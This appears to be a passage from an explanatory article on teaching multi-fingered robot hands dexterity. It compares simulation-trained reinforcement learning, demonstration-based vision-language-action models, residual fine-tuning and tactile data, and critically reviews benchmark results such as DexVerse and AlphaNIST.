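General models have done much worse at tasks that depend on careful contact. GPT-6 succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts at a puzzle task that needed precise contact and force control, according to 虎嗅. Pei describes HandsOn, an October 2026 benchmark of simulated multi-fingered hands, on which a general-purpose frontier model without extra training scored 5.2 per cent on one group of tasks and 1.9 per cent on another. These tests differ too much to compare directly, but they give little reason to expect a general model to replace a trained hand policy soon.

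Speed is another obstacle. OpenAI's block policy sent a command every 80 milliseconds, and O'Shei (2026) points out in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that running a large model in a distant data centre adds network delays. 虎嗅 infers from the job listings that OpenAI plans to let a large model choose what to do while faster programs control the motors. Such a system would still need a way to train the finger movements.

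### Learning from demonstrations

To collect demonstrations, a person usually controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands. A network then learns to reproduce the commands. This method, called behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy π to maximise

Σ log π(a_t, …, a_{t+k} | o_t)

where o_t is what the robot senses at time t and a_t to a_{t+k} are the commands that the person gave next. If the demonstrator closed the thumb at a certain moment, training makes closing the thumb more probable in similar situations. There is no reward to design and no simulator to calibrate, and demonstrations on the real robot include the real physics.

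The policy predicts a sequence of commands, called an action chunk, so that it makes fewer decisions that could go wrong. Small mistakes otherwise build up. If a finger lands a few millimetres off, the next image may show a grip that no demonstrator used, and the policy has no example of how to recover.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network already trained on large numbers of images and texts. Engineers add a part that produces robot commands and train the combined network on demonstrations. The robot can then take an instruction in words, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and the network may recognise a cup unlike any in the demonstrations.

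The main advantage of learning from demonstrations is breadth, because a company can teach a new task by collecting typically a few hundred demonstrations instead of building a new simulation and reward. Pei describes a model called π0.7 that folded laundry on a new type of robot without being trained for that task on that robot, though the robot had grippers rather than multi-fingered hands. DexGraspVLA, which does use a multi-fingered hand, grasped objects in thousands of unfamiliar cluttered scenes with a success rate above 90 per cent.

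Controlling 20 joints remotely is slow, however, and the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches. Researchers therefore also record people using their own hands. In the EgoScale project, a model trained on about 20,000 hours of first-person video improved the results of a hand with 22 degrees of freedom by a reported 54 per cent. The model's prediction error fell by roughly the same amount each time the hours of video doubled. Robotics lacked such steady improvement from additional data in Zaremba's time.

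### The evidence on multi-fingered hands

Pei concludes that reinforcement learning in simulation "remains the workhorse" for turning objects in the hand, for grasping with an arm and hand, and for skills that require controlled force, all of which are hard to demonstrate. Most published VLA results come from robots with grippers, and Pei calls the evidence on hands thin. These conclusions come from one author's reading of a large literature rather than a systematic count, but they fit the experiments described so far. Pei also notes that industry has little direct demand for in-hand reorientation, so the skill reinforcement learning does best may not be the one customers want most.

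Pei also cites *DexVerse* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark, as finding that pretraining on web data gives no generalisation advantage in controlling hands. Yao, Xu and colleagues designed 100 tasks for several arms and hands, but tested policies on only 19. They trained four kinds of policy on 50 demonstrations per task and ran each one 50 times per task. Two of the policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, are VLAs. The other two were not pretrained and use diffusion, which turns random numbers into a movement by removing noise step by step.

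| Type of task | π0.5 | OpenVLA | 3D Diffusion Policy | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and lifting (7 tasks) | 39% | 24% | 43% | 51% |
| Objects with moving parts (6) | 35% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| Using tools (3) | 26% | 15% | 35% | 21% |
| Precise contact (3) | 29% | 3% | 12% | 12% |
| All 19 | 34% | 19% | 34% | 32% |

Pretraining gave no clear advantage in these scores. All four policies failed every attempt to slide open a utility knife or push a T-shaped block into place. π0.5's lead in precise contact comes almost entirely from one task, pushing a small ball up a slope past obstacles.

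The test doesn't support Pei's claim about generalisation, because the policies attempted the same tasks they had trained on. Measuring generalisation would have required results on new tasks or objects. Yao and colleagues make the more cautious claim that pretraining does not yet give an advantage in dexterous manipulation.

Even that conclusion is uncertain because the policies differed in more than pretraining. The π0.5 version tested received camera images but not the hand's joint angles, while OpenVLA and the 3D Diffusion Policy received both joint angles and visual data. Yao and colleagues credit the ordinary Diffusion Policy's success at lifting to its use of images, but in their appendix they describe the policy as having no visual input.

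They also trained a separate diffusion policy for each task, but appear to have trained each VLA on many tasks together. If so, π0.5 matched the single-task policies with far fewer networks, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a general robot. The published comparison doesn't include a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it can't show which method is better for hands.

### Correcting a demonstration-trained policy

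A policy that imitates people can inherit their mistakes and may never do better than they did. Reinforcement learning can improve it by rewarding success. It works better after training on demonstrations, because a hand that starts with random movements almost never completes a long task and so gets almost no reward to learn from. If the hand has already learned from demonstrations to succeed in, for example, one attempt out of five, it gets rewarded often enough to improve.

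Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, tested this combination on a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. They first trained a policy on demonstrations and then stopped changing it. A second, smaller network learned to adjust its commands:

a = a_base + a_correction

For example, the first policy might bend a finger 10 degrees, and the correction might add 2 more. The first policy plans ahead in chunks of 870 numbers, while the correction handles only the 29 joints at the current step, so it has much less to learn. Keeping the corrections small also stops the robot from trying wild movements.

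The reward was 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise. A third network learned to predict how likely a command was to succeed, and training adjusted the corrections to raise that prediction. The method is "off-policy", meaning that, unlike PPO, it keeps learning from old recordings. In a simulated task, it needed about 200,000 steps, compared with 40 million for a version that used PPO.

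| Task on the real robot | Demonstrations | After imitation | Practice on the robot | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a woolly ball in a box | About 1,000, with four objects | 14% | 134 attempts, 15 minutes | 64% |
| Pass a package from hand to hand and put it in a box | About 900 | 23% | 343 attempts, 76 minutes | 64% |

The team compared the two policies from the same starting positions, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running. This is good evidence that the extra practice helped. But the practice used only the ball, the object the first policy performed worst with, so the result doesn't show an improvement across objects. More demonstrations with the ball might also have helped. In simulation, a version that only imitated its own successful attempts improved very little.

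A person still had to judge each attempt and reset the scene. The hands had only six motorised joints each, and neither task required turning an object within the fingers. Ankile and colleagues add that a policy trained this way stays close to the original strategy. If the demonstrators never used finger gaiting, small corrections are unlikely to produce it.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, used hands with 20 joints each and included a task of turning a marker pen in the hand. Most of the team works at Wuji Technology, which makes robot hands. Their training has four stages:

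1. A network learns to compress hand movements, replacing the 20 joint commands at each moment with nine numbers.
2. A VLA learns each task from 200 demonstrations, using the compressed movements.
3. The robot tries the task, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. The VLA then learns from the corrections.
4. The VLA stays fixed while reinforcement learning on the real robot trains a small correction to the compressed movements.

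Compressing control of the 20 joints into nine numbers makes trial and error more efficient. Changing the joints at random mostly produces useless twitches, but changing one of the nine numbers moves several fingers together in a pattern that occurs in real hand movements.

The finished policies succeeded in all 20 trials of each of the five tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83 per cent per task. Zhu and colleagues used the third and fourth stages only where a policy still failed systematically, so the final scores reflect the whole process, not just reinforcement learning. All five tasks used marker pens and took about 30 seconds, and the team did not aim for policies that work in new scenes. Still, this result and *FINGR*'s solutions of the 2×2×2 cube show that in-hand manipulation no longer has to begin with reinforcement learning in simulation.

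Reinforcement learning can also come before imitation. In *COWBOY*, policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation helped produce the examples that a camera-based policy learned to imitate. Figure's Helix 02, as Pei describes it, has three layers. A slow model interprets the task, a faster one sets targets for every joint, including the fingers, 200 times a second, and a small network controls the whole body 1,000 times a second. Figure trained the small network using more than 1,000 hours of human movement and reinforcement learning in simulation. This description comes from the company and doesn't include a measure of how much reinforcement learning contributed.

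### Which data does dexterity need?

Researchers who favour simulation can point out that it supplies practice no person could demonstrate. In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on twenty assembly tasks, including fitting gears, nuts and connectors, some only 4 millimetres across. The robot received no demonstrations and was rewarded only for success. To make early success possible, the researchers started some attempts with the part almost in place, and favoured starting points from which the policy succeeded about half the time.

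| Training | Success with a reward only for completion | Success with extra rewards for reaching and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all twenty tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| A separate policy for each task | 81.4% | 78.3% |

The shared policy did better than the specialists when the reward was simple. One reward and one policy covered all twenty tasks, which partly answers Dmitry Berenson's criticism of OpenAI's projects as isolated tasks, although somebody still had to model every part. The robot also found methods an engineer might not have planned, such as putting a peg down and picking it up again near one end to leave more of it free for insertion. But the robot had a two-finger gripper, and the success rates come from training in a simulator, which may get the fine contact wrong.

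The case for demonstrations is that people already know how to do the tasks, and their recordings cover far more of the world than any simulation. But the kind of recording matters as much as the quantity. Pei cites tests of the Liber-0 model in which 10,000 hours of recordings from people wearing gloves were more useful than two million hours of web video. The DexWild project got better results with a 2:1 ratio of human to robot data than with 5:1. According to O'Shei, MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake argues that companies working in factories collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce.

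Rodney Brooks objects that most of these recordings leave out touch. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that training humanoids on videos of people at work would not make them dexterous. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video records none of their signals. Brooks also rejected the comparison with speech and image recognition. Systems in those fields could learn from huge datasets because engineers had spent decades developing ways to record and transmit sound and pictures, and no comparable technology exists for touch. On this view, robots need better sensors and a way to record touch before they can learn dexterity.

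Pei describes a touch model trained on about 3,000 hours of recordings from 21 kinds of sensor, whereas Liber-0 draws on about 2.2 million hours of data.

Robot hands can do some tasks with less touch sensing than people have. OpenAI's hand and DeXtreme turned blocks without touch sensors, and another hand rotated objects without sight, using only simple on/off contact sensors. Those hands had either good tracking of the object or a fairly forgiving task, so these results don't show that a robot could thread a needle or fasten a button with so little touch sensing.

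Results from remote control also show that missing touch can't be the only thing holding the policies back. The people who recorded the DexVerse demonstrations watched the simulated hand through a headset and presumably felt nothing, yet they completed tasks at which every trained policy failed. According to Pei, teams at a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, where hands picked up beans with tweezers and weighed out powder, found it much harder to qualify with autonomous robots than with remotely controlled ones. Brooks could answer that the operators had a lifetime of touch to draw on, and that a robot would still need to acquire that experience.

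Researchers can also combine touch with demonstrations. In a project called UVTA, researchers recorded people's hand movements and touch together, and the resulting policies succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier method that used vision and touch. Results were still improving at 1,000 human demonstrations per task. Because the earlier method also used touch, the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of recording people than for the value of touch. Most models that combine touch with language have so far succeeded with grippers or at inserting parts, and Pei finds no proof that every task needs touch.
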